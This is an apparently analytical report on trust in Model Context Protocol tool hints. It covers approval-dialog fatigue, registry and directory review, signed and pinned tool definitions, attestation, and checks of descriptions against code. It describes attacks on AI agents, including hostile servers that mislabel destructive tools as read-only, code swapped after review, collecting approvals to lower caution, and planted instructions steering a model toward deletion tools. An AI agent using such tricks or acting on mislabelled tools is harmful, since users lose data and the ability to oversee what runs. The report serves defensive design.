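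A few such authors would barely change a survey's results. If 20 hostile tools with waivers were added to 1,000 honest destructive tools, 54 of which have waivers, the share of tools that run without an approval dialog would rise only from 5.4% to 7.3%. But more than a quarter of the tools running without a dialog would be hostile.

Even as a measure of honest error, 5.4% is probably too low, because the figure across all hosts is at least 10.6% once the filter's misses are counted. The 10.6% is a minimum because the researchers assumed that tools the filter never found have no hints and would trigger a dialog.

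They suggest a stricter version, roughly what the `writes` mode does, where the host skips the dialog only for tools marked read-only. This would catch tools mistakenly marked `destructiveHint: false`, but it would also show more dialogs. A hostile author would mark the tool read-only instead. The one-way rule with h at 1 doesn't have this gap, but it shows dialogs that truthful waivers would have avoided.

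### Prompt fatigue

The one-way rule prevents a server's hints from making the host less cautious, but a dialog helps only if the user reads it. Yao and colleagues measured whether a person has to make a decision, and they note that the person may do so without reading the question. Their figures for unapproved calls are therefore a best case for any rule that relies on dialogs.

In an invented example, a user sees 100 dialogs, ten of which precede harmful calls that would cost $50 each. The user stops 80% of the harmful calls, so the losses are $100. Other servers then mark harmless tools as destructive, which adds 400 dialogs. The tired user now stops only 40% of the harmful calls, and the losses rise to $300. At 10 cents per dialog, the total cost rises from $110 to $350, although no server has lowered the host's level of caution for any call. The formal guarantee can therefore hold while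 the user ends up worse off.

An author who worries about blame may mark every tool destructive, and a template can do the same by accident. A hostile author might do it to get users into the habit of clicking "allow" before a harmful call comes. This could backfire, because users may remove a server that keeps interrupting them.

Some evidence suggests that users do stop checking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions ran with automatic approval. Some users turned on a mode that allows everything because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by showing the command `python3 setup.py` but not what the script would do to the user's files. (Some reports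 fall into both groups.) Incident reports can't show how often an overloaded user lets a harmful call through, since nobody files a report when nothing goes wrong.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, the share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Code review is slower and more deliberate than answering a dialog, so the comparison is loose. The agents' code may also have improved, or the reviewers may have learned what needed attention, but both changes are in the direction that fatigue would produce.

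A host that asked for approval unless a tool was marked safe would ask about non-destructive tools roughly two and a half times as often as hosts do under present defaults. That estimate covers only tools the filter flagged as possibly destructive. On a server without hints, the user would also have to approve every plain read. Afsar found a median of eight tools per server in the registry sample, but one server in twenty had about 46 or more.

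Users who find this intolerable can turn the dialogs off. In Codex, the setting OpenAI documents for this is `--ask-for-approval never`. Choosing "always allow" for one tool at a time is less drastic, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that it silently widens what the agent may do without asking. Either choice sets h to 0, which leaves the one-way rule with only the server's own warnings.

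A host that learns from its user's past answers could lower h without anyone choosing to. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If such a host stops asking about a tool after 20 approvals in a row, a hostile server could mark a harmless tool destructive, collect the 20 approvals, and then change the code behind it. The server would have lowered h by adding caution, which breaks the one condition the rule's guarantee depends on. A host that uses the rule should therefore not treat approvals prompted by a server's own warnings as evidence that the server's tools are safe.

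A host could also use warnings to change what its dialogs show, without changing how many appear. If it already asks about every unknown tool, it could show a short question for most of them and a fuller one for those marked destructive, with the file's path and whether the user can undo the change. The hint would then have an effect even under the pessimistic defaults. But users might learn to treat the short dialog as a sign of safety, and a hostile author could get that dialog by omitting the hint. To keep a missing warning from acting as a waiver, the host would have to state in the short dialog that the tool's author has declared nothing.

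## Can a registry vouch for what a server declares?

Users often find MCP servers through third-party lists, whose maintainers could check each server's hints before any host acts on them. How well this works depends on the type of list. An open registry checks that each server's name belongs to its publisher and accepts almost anyone who passes. A curated directory also reviews the servers it lists.

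### What the open registry checks

The official MCP Registry is open to publishers and launched as a preview in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Publishing a server under `io.github.alice/` requires logging in to GitHub as alice, and publishing under `com.example/` requires proving control of example.com with a DNS record or a file on the site. Only the owners of a GitHub organisation can publish under its name, because otherwise any member could overwrite its servers.

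The Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry stores only a pointer to the software. Glama's *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements* (2026), a mirror of the official rules, lists the public package libraries that an entry may point to, such as npm and PyPI. The package must name the registry entry (for npm, in a field called `mcpName`), which shows that the same publisher controls both.

These checks stop some impersonation. Whoever published the fake postmark-mcp couldn't have listed it under Postmark's own domain, but could have listed it under a personal GitHub account with `postmark-mcp` as the second half of the name.

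The registry doesn't check hints, because it never receives them. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 72,606 version records in the registry in August 2026 and found no tool definitions in them. The registry's format has no place for them. A publisher can attach up to 4 kilobytes of custom metadata, but hints placed there would still be the publisher's claims.

The Model Context Protocol registry leaves security scanning to the package libraries and to the directories that build on it. According to the security company Socket, registry maintainer Tadas Antanavicius said before the launch that scanning source code and countering planted instructions in tool descriptions would wait for later versions. Under the registry's moderation policy, users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't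 work, but they keep servers that are buggy or have security vulnerabilities. They would presumably also keep a server with careless hints.

### What two curated directories require

Anthropic and OpenAI each run a directory for their own hosts, and both make hints compulsory.

Anthropic's directory lists remote MCP servers as "connectors". Every tool needs a title and either `readOnlyHint: true` if it only reads data or `destructiveHint: true` if it modifies or deletes data. Anthropic states that these hints determine permissions in Claude. Read-only tools can run without a confirmation for each call, while destructive tools always prompt the user, so the hints carry a lot of safety weight. Anthropic also rejects any tool that accepts both read and write requests through a single `method` argument, which excludes some tools that no fixed label could describe accurately.

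OpenAI's directory for ChatGPT and Codex lists MCP servers as parts of "plugins". OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require developers to set three hints, all but `idempotentHint`, to true or false on every tool. The guidelines settle some questions that the protocol leaves open. For example, sending an email that can't be recalled counts as destructive, and a private account counts as a closed world even if another company hosts it. OpenAI adds that hints "do not grant permission" and don't replace human confirmation of irreversible operations.

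The same tool may need different labels in OpenAI's and Anthropic's directories. A tool that only adds a note to a notebook should have `destructiveHint: false` under OpenAI's rules, but adding a note arguably modifies data, which would call for `destructiveHint: true` under Anthropic's.

| | MCP Registry | Anthropic's directory | OpenAI's directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's identity | Control of a GitHub account or domain | A paid Claude plan, with no proof of domain ownership | A verified person or business that controls the server's domain |
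| Hints | Not stored | Read-only or destructive hint on every tool | Three hints on every tool |
| Who tests the tools | Nobody | The developer, plus Anthropic's reviewers for Verified connectors | The developer and OpenAI, through automated checks and a review team |
| A later change to a tool's definition | Not recorded | Takes effect when the developer deploys it | Takes effect after automated checks |
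| What a false hint can lead to | Removal if the server is malware | A demand to correct it, or loss of the listing | Rejection, a delayed update or removal |

### Who tests the labels?

For most connectors in Anthropic's directory, only the developer has to run the tools. Anthropic's online form flags missing hints and asks the developer to confirm having run every tool. An automatic scan then checks the server against the directory's policy, and by default Anthropic lists the server as a "Community" connector. Anthropic picks some of the most useful connectors for a slower "Verified" review, where reviewers functionally test each tool.

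A functional test can show that `list_files` returns a list of files, but it may not reveal what else the tool does. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Connector verification* described Verified connectors as reviewed "for quality and security". Anthropic now says that it tests them for quality and compatibility, and that verification is not a security audit.

Before users connect a Community connector, Claude reminds them that nobody has reviewed it in depth. After that, according to Anthropic, the connector's tools run the same way as a Verified connector's. A `readOnlyHint: true` that only an automatic scan has checked can therefore remove the same confirmation dialogs as one on a tool that a reviewer has tested. Anthropic runs both the directory and the host, so it could let the hint remove dialogs only for Verified connectors.

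OpenAI's reviewers have more evidence. In *Upload and submit your plugin*, OpenAI asks developers for a video, five requests the plugin should handle, three it shouldn't, and a test account if the plugin requires a login. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* lists hints that don't match a tool's behaviour among the common reasons for rejection. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer quoted one such rejection, which included a request to justify each hint "based on the tool's actual behavior". OpenAI used to require these justifications from everyone, but now developers have to explain a hint only if they appeal against an automated finding.

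Both companies test a remote server from the outside. They can compare a hint with the tool's name, description and results, but usually not with the server's code. The developer also sets up the reviewers' test account, so a hostile server could detect that account and behave well while reviewers use it.

### When the server changes after review

Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* tells developers to deploy tool changes to their own server without resubmitting the connector. A developer could therefore make a read-only tool delete files without waiting for a reviewer, although Anthropic does require a reviewer's approval for edits to a connector's tagline or icon. An earlier version of the page said there was "no scheduled re-review". The current version omits that sentence, and Anthropic's directory policy mentions "initial and ongoing reviews" but gives no schedule.

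OpenAI checks definitions more often, scanning each published server daily and comparing its tools with the definitions it has approved. If a definition has changed, ChatGPT keeps using the old one until the new one passes automated checks. New tools are also unavailable until they pass. A hostile author therefore gains nothing by changing a hint to `readOnlyHint: true` after the review unless the automated checks accept the change.

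However, OpenAI keeps a copy of the tool's definition, not of the server's code. Suppose it approves a tool called `search_orders`, truthfully marked read-only. If the developer then deploys code that also cancels the orders it finds, the name, description and hints stay the same, so the daily comparison shows no difference.

Holding back new definitions can also delay an honest warning. If an author makes a tool destructive and updates its hint to match, the new code runs as soon as the author deploys it, but ChatGPT keeps using the old hint until the next scan finds the change and the change passes the checks. OpenAI could avoid this by immediately applying changes that call for more caution and holding back only those that call for less. It already removes deleted tools as soon as a scan finds them missing.

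### How often do listings change?

Kraishan's census covers 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. For these servers, Kraishan compared each version's description, packages and remote endpoints (the web addresses where a server can be reached) with those of the previous version. At least one of these changed on 51.1% of the servers. On 40.6%, Kraishan counted a "silent" change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed. 370 servers (4.2%) moved an endpoint to a different host under the same registry name.

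Most of these changes were probably less alarming than "silent" suggests. Kraishan counts every rewritten description as silent, and about 90% of the servers in that group had rewritten theirs. The registry limits descriptions to 100 characters, so many of these changes may just be new slogans.

The moved endpoints matter more, because a new host could belong to someone else. Kraishan thinks most were routine migrations, but notes that neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. The effect on existing users depends on the client. Anthropic keeps existing connections on the old address when a listing's address changes, while OpenAI requires a new plugin and a new review when a server moves to a different host.

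In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) found far fewer changes in the same registry. Bharti reconstructed 120 snapshots covering 30 April to 28 July 2026. Of the servers that appeared often enough to follow, 75.2% never changed any field of their entry. Within 30 days, 11.9% of servers changed something and only 3.3% changed their description.

Most of the gap comes from which servers are counted. Kraishan's percentages exclude every server with only one version, because this method can't detect a change in them. Counting those servers as unchanged lowers the 51.1% to 21.0%.

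| Study | Servers counted | Period | Changed anything measured | Changed the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan, as published | 8,900 with several versions | Up to 11 months | 51.1% | 36.4% |
| Kraishan, recalculated | All 21,643 | Up to 11 months | 21.0% | 15.0% |
| Bharti | All servers present at the start | 30 days | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| Bharti | All servers present at the start | 89 days | 19.1% | 6.9% |

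The rest of the gap is mainly in the descriptions, and the timing of the two studies probably explains much of it. Kraishan's version records go back to September 2025 and include each server's first days. Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days. Bharti's percentages cover only servers already listed when the count began, so they miss many of these early edits. Bharti also found that new servers change most. Among servers that could be followed for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

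The two studies are therefore compatible. Most registry entries are stable for months, while a minority change often, especially soon after publication. But neither study observed the live tools or their hints. Bharti warns that a server with a stable entry still needs checking, because its tools can change while the entry stays the same.

### Can popularity or past stability replace a review?

A registry too large to review by hand might decide which servers to trust using signals that take less work to check. Kraishan tested several such signals by scanning the source code of 14,353 servers for eight kinds of weakness, such as accepting network connections without a login. The scan did not check for false hints, so the results concern general security rather than the accuracy of labels.

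The scanner also raises many false alarms. When Kraishan checked 294 of its findings by hand, 165 were real, a pooled precision of 0.56. Precision ranged from 0.93 for software dependencies without a fixed version to 0.17 for command injection, where an attacker's input can run as a command. The scanner reported a serious weakness in 11.1% of servers. Kraishan lowers that to about 7.6% after allowing for false alarms.

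Popularity predicted safety only weakly. GitHub stars had almost no correlation with the number of findings. After Kraishan controlled for code size, project age and a few other features, the odds of a serious finding were 22% lower for each unit of log stars, or each time the number of stars nearly tripled. Together, these features explained little of the variation between servers. False alarms may hide a stronger relationship, but a directory would have little evidence for trusting a server's hints on the basis of its stars.

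Instability was more informative, since servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding. Kraishan suggests that careless development may cause both, so a history of changes could help a directory choose which servers to examine first.

In Bharti's results, ranking servers by how often their descriptions had changed and rechecking the top 5% would catch only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next. Few servers have any earlier changes, and about half of the new changes are on servers that weren't listed when the ranking was made. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash (a short fingerprint of the text) changes, and sweeping the whole registry from time to time. Rechecking changed descriptions would mean about 39 reviews a day, and a weekly sweep about 2,700.

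A review can also be out of date from the start. Bharti runs a scanner that assesses registry descriptions, and 747 of its 18,543 current verdicts, about 4%, were for text that was no longer published. In 379 of those cases, the scanner was using an old copy of the registry and assessed text that had already been replaced.

### What review adds to a hint

Directory rules help when server authors are careless. Most tools in Afsar's registry sample had no hints, and a directory can refuse to list a server until every tool has them. An earlier FAQ, Anthropic's *What is MCP?*, attributes 30% of rejections to missing hints. Automated checks can also catch contradictions, such as a tool called `delete_note` that is marked read-only.

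But a compulsory label may still be inaccurate. P3P showed that developers may copy whatever gets them past a filter, and in Anthropic's directory a read-only hint both satisfies the rule and avoids the dialogs. Any assurance that the label is accurate comes from the reviewers' tests, which most Community connectors don't get.

The threat of delisting deters a hostile author only if the expected loss outweighs the gain from lying. A company that finds many customers through ChatGPT or Claude has a lot to lose, and OpenAI's identity checks make it harder for a delisted author to return under another name. OpenAI and Anthropic also refuse to list tools that transfer money, which removes the easiest cover for one of the most profitable kinds of theft, though a listed tool could still steal data.

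The threat is weaker in the open registry. Only 133 of the 19,099 servers Bharti observed were missing at the end of the 89 days, for whatever reason. When the maintainers remove a server, they mark its entry as deleted but leave the metadata accessible, and the operators of other directories decide whether to drop it. Deleting an entry doesn't remove copies of the server that users have already installed.

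How long a review stays valid depends on who controls the running code. Docker (2025), which packages software to run in isolated containers, ties each MCP server that it builds for its catalogue to one commit, a recorded state of the source code. A review of the hints stays valid for anyone who runs that build. Anthropic and OpenAI have no such control over the remote servers in their directories, whose operators can replace the code minutes after a test. A host could reasonably use a recent review to skip dialogs for tools that can do little damage. For a tool that could empty a mailbox, the host would also have to trust the operator not to change the code.

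## What does a signature on tool metadata prove?

A digital signature lets a host check that a tool's definition comes from a particular publisher and hasn't changed since the publisher signed it. If the signature covers the hints, the host can check the same for them, but not whether they are true. MCP has no signatures on tool definitions, though several outside designs add them.

### Signing a definition step by step

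*Tool Metadata Poisoning* presents a scheme called the Canonical Tool Manifest Specification (CTMS). Like most such schemes, it comes down to five steps.

1. The publisher chooses which fields to sign and writes them in a standard form, with the keys in a fixed order and no extra spaces.
2. The publisher computes the hash, or fingerprint, of this text. Changing one character gives a completely different fingerprint.
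3. The publisher signs the text or its fingerprint with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key should be able to make it.
4. The publisher gets the public key to hosts by a route that an attacker can't interfere with.
5. Each time the server lists its tools, the host rebuilds the standard text from the listing, computes the fingerprint and checks it against the signed one. If they differ, the host blocks the tool.

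For a tool called `list_files`, a shortened version of the standard text might be:

```json
{"annotations":{"readOnlyHint":true},"description":"List the files in a folder","name":"list_files"}
```

The standard form matters because two programs can write the same definition differently. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), another proposal for signing MCP data, gives the example of the number 1.0, which JavaScript writes as `1` and Python as `1.0`. Without a standard form, an unaltered definition could fail the signature check.

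Distributing the key is harder. CTMS uses Sigstore, a free signing service, so that publishers don't have to manage long-lived keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that account. It also records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. But the host still has to know which account to expect. The same problem arises in *SPEC Tool Signing v1*, a format that can carry the public key next to the signature. If a host trusted that key, an attacker could replace the definition, the signature and the key together.

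A signature can prove something about a tool's hints only if the signed fields include them. CTMS signs seven fields, including the annotations, and *SPEC Tool Signing v1* covers the whole definition apart from the signature itself. Sharif's tool signature covers only the name, the description, the input schema and the author's web origin, so it would still be valid if someone changed `readOnlyHint` from false to true. In Sharif's design the server also signs each message it sends, including the tool list, but an attacker who has taken over the server and its key can sign those messages too.

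A definition with a valid signature can also be out of date. Suppose an honest publisher marks `archive_project` read-only by mistake, signs the definition, and later signs a corrected one. An attacker who controls the server could send the old definition with its signature. To catch this, the host needs to know which version is current. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* examines signed releases that come with separate signed metadata identifying the current release.

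### A false label with a valid signature

Suppose that `list_files` really deletes files. Its author sets `readOnlyHint` to true and signs the definition shown above. The host rebuilds the text, gets the same fingerprint, and finds that the signature matches the author's key. Every check passes because none of them involves the tool's code.

The designers of these schemes acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't prove a tool behaves as described. *Tool Metadata Poisoning* states that a tool described as reading a file will pass verification even if it deletes the file. Sharif writes that implementers shouldn't treat a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe to run.

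A signature on tool metadata proves only that someone with a particular private key signed that exact text. Whether it identifies a person or company depends on how carefully someone checked that the key belonged to them, and anyone who steals the key can sign too.

A signature is still useful if the host already has a reason to believe the publisher. On the company file server described earlier, the host relies on the company's developers to label their tools truthfully, and a signature confirms that the labels are theirs. If the author is unknown, the signature confirms that the stranger wrote the labels, which the host had already assumed. *Tool Metadata Poisoning* argues that a signed malicious description is more dangerous than an unsigned legitimate one. That seems right if hosts or users read "verified" as "safe".

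Signing also limits what an attacker can do after taking over an honest server, if the publisher keeps the private key somewhere else. The attacker can't mark a new tool read-only under the publisher's name, or relabel an existing one, without failing the signature check. But the attacker can still replace the code behind `list_files` and leave its signed definition unchanged. Each tool the publisher has truthfully marked read-only is another one the attacker can misuse this way.

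### Pinning a definition without a signature

A host can detect changes without a signature by using hash pinning. It stores a fingerprint of a tool's definition when the user first approves the tool, then compares it with the fingerprint of the definition in each later listing. This requires no keys and no cooperation from the server's author. In Sharif's version, the host stores one fingerprint for each combination of server address and tool name. If a fingerprint changes, the host can ask the user, reject the tool, or accept the new definition.

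The stored fingerprint has to include the hints. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for a program that inspects traffic between agents and servers, defines a "drift alert" as a notice that a tool's schema differs from a stored baseline. If the baseline contained only the schema, checking against it would not detect a changed hint.

Pinning and signatures detect different things. The table applies when both cover the hints and the host checking signatures keeps no record of earlier definitions.

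| Event | Pinning alone | Signature alone |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker without the publisher's key changes a hint | Noticed | Noticed |
| The publisher changes a hint and signs again | Noticed | Missed |
| The host's first contact is with an impostor | Missed | Noticed, if the host knows the real publisher's key |
| The hint was false from the start | Missed | Missed |
| The code changes but the definition doesn't | Missed | Missed |

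A host can combine the two methods, but the last two rows stay the same because both methods compute a fingerprint of the definition, which doesn't include the code.

For a server that runs on the user's own machine, the host can fingerprint the whole package instead. The releases in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* use one hash for the manifest, the code and its dependencies, so changing the code changes the fingerprint. But *MCP-38* points out that a server can still load more code while it runs, which changes its behaviour without changing the package. Users of a remote server have no package to check.

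### Metere's attested admission

Alfredo Metere developed *Attested Tool-Server Admission* so that an agent called Enclawed could use Google's Gmail, Calendar and Drive servers without getting access to every tool they offer. The design lets an organisation decide which servers its agents may use and how sensitive the data involved may be. It does this through a signed clearance, a list of permitted tools and an audit log.

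The clearance is a short signed document that the server publishes at a fixed web address. It names the server, its publisher and a sensitivity level. The levels are ranked, for example public (0), internal (1), confidential (2) and restricted (3). A server qualifies if its level is at least as high as the call requires.

Before the first tool call, the host checks the clearance in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. The signer's key must be on the host's list of trusted signers, unexpired, and approved on that list for the claimed level. A key approved only for internal data therefore can't clear a server for restricted data, even if the signature is valid. Then the signature must match and the level must be high enough. If the document names the web addresses it applies to, the server's address must be among them.

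Even after these checks pass, the agent can use only the tools on the host's list for that server. For Gmail, the list includes `list_labels`, `search_threads` and `create_draft`. If a planted instruction leads the model to request `delete_everything`, the host refuses before it sends anything, regardless of what the server has advertised or what hints the tool carries.

The host records each decision in a log where every entry depends on the one before, so an auditor can tell if someone has removed or back-dated an entry. One edition of Enclawed refuses a server that fails the checks, while the other warns the host and lets it explicitly choose to go ahead.

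Metere had a language model generate 27,025 different tool names meant to get past the list of permitted tools, as well as 14,378 forged clearances. The host refused them all, which is unsurprising because it accepts only exact matches and the model had no trusted key. A smaller set of tests was more informative because it exposed a weakness in how an earlier version tied a clearance to a web address. None of the tests checked whether an approved server behaves as it claims.

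The signer can be anyone whose key the host's operator has approved for that level. In Metere's sample document, the key appears to belong to the server's own publisher. The rules don't require the signer to have tested any tools. An optional field can record a level of verification such as "tested", but the host's only evidence for it is the signer's claim.

The clearance also applies to the server as a whole, not to the hints on its tools. Metere acknowledges that a server could pass the checks with a tool declared read-only and later change that tool so it modifies data. The design leaves this to a separate monitoring system.

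Google doesn't publish or sign a clearance for its servers. In the case that prompted the design, the host relies instead on a signed extension that comes with Enclawed and registers Google's server with its permitted tools. The judgement that protects the user therefore comes from the host's side.

### ETDI's signed versions

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) focuses on tools that change after approval. In its Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, the tool's provider signs a definition containing the tool's name, description, input and output schemas, version number and required permissions. Any change to the definition requires a new signed version. The paper doesn't list MCP's hints among the signed fields, although an implementer could add them.

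| What the host receives | What the host does |
|---|---|
| An invalid signature | Rejects the tool |
| A valid definition for a new tool | Asks the user to approve it |
| The approved version, unchanged | Keeps the approval |
| The approved version number with different content | Asks again |
| A newer version | Asks again |
| An older version | Logs a warning and follows local policy |

The tool provider signs its own claims, and nobody else has to check them first. In a variant based on the login standard OAuth, an identity provider issues a signed token that names the tool, its version and its permissions. The token makes it harder to impersonate another company's tool, but the identity provider vouches for who the tool provider is, not for what the code does.

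Bhatt and colleagues also try to cover some changes to the service behind the definition. A provider can include a fingerprint of its API contract in the definition. The contract formally describes the requests the service accepts and the replies it gives. If it changes, the definition has to change too, and the host asks the user for approval again.

A signature check would probably miss one of the paper's own examples, in which a tool called "Daily Wallpaper" starts out by fetching and setting pictures. Its provider later changes the server code, keeping the same version number, so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial information and uploads what it finds. If the provider leaves the definition and the API contract unchanged, all the fingerprints still match. The signature alone wouldn't stop the theft, but the host could by enforcing the permissions the user approved,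 which cover only internet access and changing the wallpaper.

ETDI also adds more dialogs, because every update from an honest provider triggers a new question for the user. The user would have to answer it mostly from the provider's own description of the new version.

### Proposals for MCP and signed cards in A2A

MCP has adopted neither design. Metere's paper lists submission to the MCP maintainers as future work, but its acknowledgements cite companion proposal 2809 in the protocol's repository.

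Model Context Protocol now has a Security Interest Group whose work includes signed assertions about servers and the keys that hosts should trust. *ProbeID* (2026), a paper on verifying the identity of MCP tools, dates the group's charter to 13 June 2026. The group also discusses whether a change after approval should count as a new version, a reason to ask the user again, or a security event. It leaves the design of hints to a separate group on tool annotations, so a rule about how much a signed hint should count would probably need both groups.

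Sharif has submitted MCPS as an Internet-Draft, a working document for the body that develops internet standards. It defines five trust levels, from 0 to 4. A server vouched for only by its own operator always gets level 0. At level 3, an outside authority has confirmed that the operator controls the server's web address, and at level 4 the authority has also carried out a security audit. Only level 4 requires anyone other than the author to have examined the software. But any organisation can run such an authority, so the value of the audit depends on who did it.

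The August 2026 revision of Sharif's draft still leaves hints out of the tool signature. It also relies on an opening exchange between client and server that MCP removed in July (Siddique, 2026, *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*). The draft would therefore need changes to work with the current protocol.

Signed metadata is further along in Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents use to give each other tasks. Each agent publishes a card with its address, its skills and the login it requires. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that cards gained a signature field in July 2025 and that version 1.0 of the protocol specified exactly how to sign and check them. A signature can expose an attacker who copies a trusted card and changes only the address. According to the documentation of AG2, a framework for building agents, a signature still works after someone has stored the card or passed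 it on through a registry, whereas encryption protects the connection.

A2A makes signing agent cards optional. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that whoever runs the client still has to decide which signers to accept and what to do when someone withdraws a key. Ghumare likewise separates checking the signature from deciding whether to trust the organisation behind it. A card describes an agent's skills with names, tags and examples that have no standard meaning, so even a signed card gives little evidence of what the agent will do.

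### Stronger statements

The same cryptography can support stronger statements than "I published this". They differ in what they establish about a hint such as `readOnlyHint: true`.

| Statement | Who vouches for it | What it establishes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed definition | The publisher | The publisher made this claim | Whether it is true |
| Build provenance | A build service | This package came from this source code | What the source code does |
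| Remote attestation | The maker of the processor | This code is running on the server | What the code does |
| Signed finding | A reviewer | The reviewer judged the hint correct for this version | Whether the reviewer was right, and whether the server runs that version |
| Machine-checked proof | Nobody, since the host checks it | The code has a stated property | Whether the property matches the hint, and whether the server runs that code |

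Build provenance is a signed record of how a package was built, including the source code and build service used. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely used framework for such records, and publishers often sign them with Sigstore. This record can expose a package that an attacker built elsewhere and published with a stolen token. It helps less if harmful code enters the normal build through a dependency, because the record is accurate even though the package is harmful.

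Remote attestation concerns the code that is running now. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. The processor signs a hash of the program, and an outsider can verify the signature using the chip maker's published keys. A host could then tell whether a remote server is still running the code that someone reviewed.

Siddique describes cMCP, an open-source project that applies this to MCP. Its gateway runs in the protected area, checks every tool call against a written policy, and produces signed records of its decisions. An outsider can confirm which policy the gateway applied without trusting its operator. The protection currently covers the gateway but not the tool server, so the records show which tools the agent called but not what those tools did.

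Siddique also warns that the protection assumes the attacker has no physical access to the machine. An attack called TEE.fail extracted signing keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems with a device that cost less than $1,000. A hostile author who runs a server on their own hardware has that access, so attestation is more convincing when a reputable cloud company owns the machine.

A reviewer's signed finding addresses whether a hint is true if it names the exact package and what the reviewer looked for. Provenance and attestation do not address this. For example, a reviewer could sign a statement that `list_files`, in the package with a given fingerprint, never writes to the disk. The host then relies on the reviewer's competence and honesty instead of the author's.

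The statements are more useful together. Suppose a reviewer has examined one version of the source code, build provenance shows that a package was built from that version, and attestation shows that the remote server is running that package. A host that trusts the reviewer, the build service and the hardware then has good grounds to believe the hint, even if the author is a stranger.

A machine-checked proof could remove the need to trust the reviewer. In 1997 George Necula described proof-carrying code, in which the user's system sets a precise safety rule and the author supplies a program with a proof that it obeys the rule. The user's system checks the proof against the program before running it. Finding a proof can take a lot of work, but checking one is quick and mechanical. The author can be anonymous or hostile, because a false proof fails the check. The program doesn't need a signature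 either. If someone alters it in transit, the proof usually no longer fits, and if it still fits, the altered program also obeys the rule.

It is hard to state the right property to prove. "This program never calls a function that writes to the disk" is precise enough to prove, but a tool could obey that rule and still delete records in an online database. "Not destructive" is harder to define, since people disagree about whether sending an email counts as destructive. A proof also covers a particular program, so a host using a remote server would also need attestation that the server is running that program.

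### Tracing a false claim to its author

An ordinary signature can still make hints more reliable by making lies easier to punish. A hostile server can send `readOnlyHint: true` to a victim and a truthful label to an investigator. Without a signature, the victim's log proves little, because the victim could have edited it. If the author signed the false hint, the victim can show the signed definition to a registry, a court or other users. Sharif notes that signed messages can serve as evidence of who sent what, and may therefore have legal consequences.

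The victim also has to show what the tool did, and the signed definition doesn't help with that. A backup might reveal that files disappeared after a call, but if a remote tool secretly copies data, the victim may have no record of it.

Signatures therefore raise the expected penalty for lying, but they deter a lie only if that penalty exceeds the author's gain. They add almost nothing to the penalty when the author signs with a throwaway account. If a thief signs with a stolen key, the evidence points to the honest publisher, and a guilty publisher can claim that someone stole the key. A public log such as Sigstore's helps somewhat, because publishers can watch it for signatures they didn't make.

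Traceability also works only against authors who make false statements. A signature might have helped identify the author of postmark-mcp, but that attack didn't depend on a false hint, so there would have been no signed false statement to punish the author for.

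## Can declared behaviour be checked against what the tool does?

A signature shows who made a claim about a tool, but not whether the claim is true. To check that, a tester can read the tool's code (static checking) or run the tool and watch its effects (dynamic checking). Both methods work better against careless authors than against hostile ones, who can prepare for the test.

### Comparing a description with the code

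Shi, Zhang and colleagues built DCIChecker, the subject of *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, to find tools whose code doesn't match their description. They call a tool inconsistent if

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim.

Φ is the tool's function and Ψ is the set of its effects on the environment. Both are considered as the description claims them and as the code produces them. A tool therefore fails if it does a different job from the one described, or if it has an effect that the description doesn't disclose. For example, a weather tool fails on the second count if it also saves the user's queries to a profile without disclosing this. A tool doesn't fail on that count merely because its description discloses an effect that never happens.

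DCIChecker first gathers the code behind each tool. It finds the function that runs when the model calls the tool and follows calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep. It leaves out common harmless libraries. It also lists calls that could have side effects, such as network requests and file deletions, along with their arguments when it can determine them.

A language model then compares the description with this bundle of code twice, once to judge whether they are consistent and once to judge whether they are inconsistent. On 400 tools that the researchers labelled by hand, the model found only 47% of the inconsistent ones with the first prompt alone. With the second, it found all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged were consistent. When the two answers conflict, the model receives both explanations in a third prompt and decides between them, as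 it did for 153 of the 400 tools.

Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 17,030 tools with a usable description, all from servers written in Python. It flagged 1,907 of them, or 11.2%, and 775 of the 2,214 servers had at least one flagged tool. The most common fault was a description that overstated what the code did. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of the cases, or about 470 tools. One tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service.

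DCIChecker tests descriptions, not the four hints, and either can be accurate when the other is wrong. A tool whose description correctly says it deletes files would pass even if its author had marked it read-only. A tool described as searching cloud storage would fail if it searched only local files, even if its read-only hint were correct. The 11.2% is therefore not an error rate for hints. The undeclared side effects are closer to hint errors, but they include heavy use of disk space or processing time, which no hint covers.

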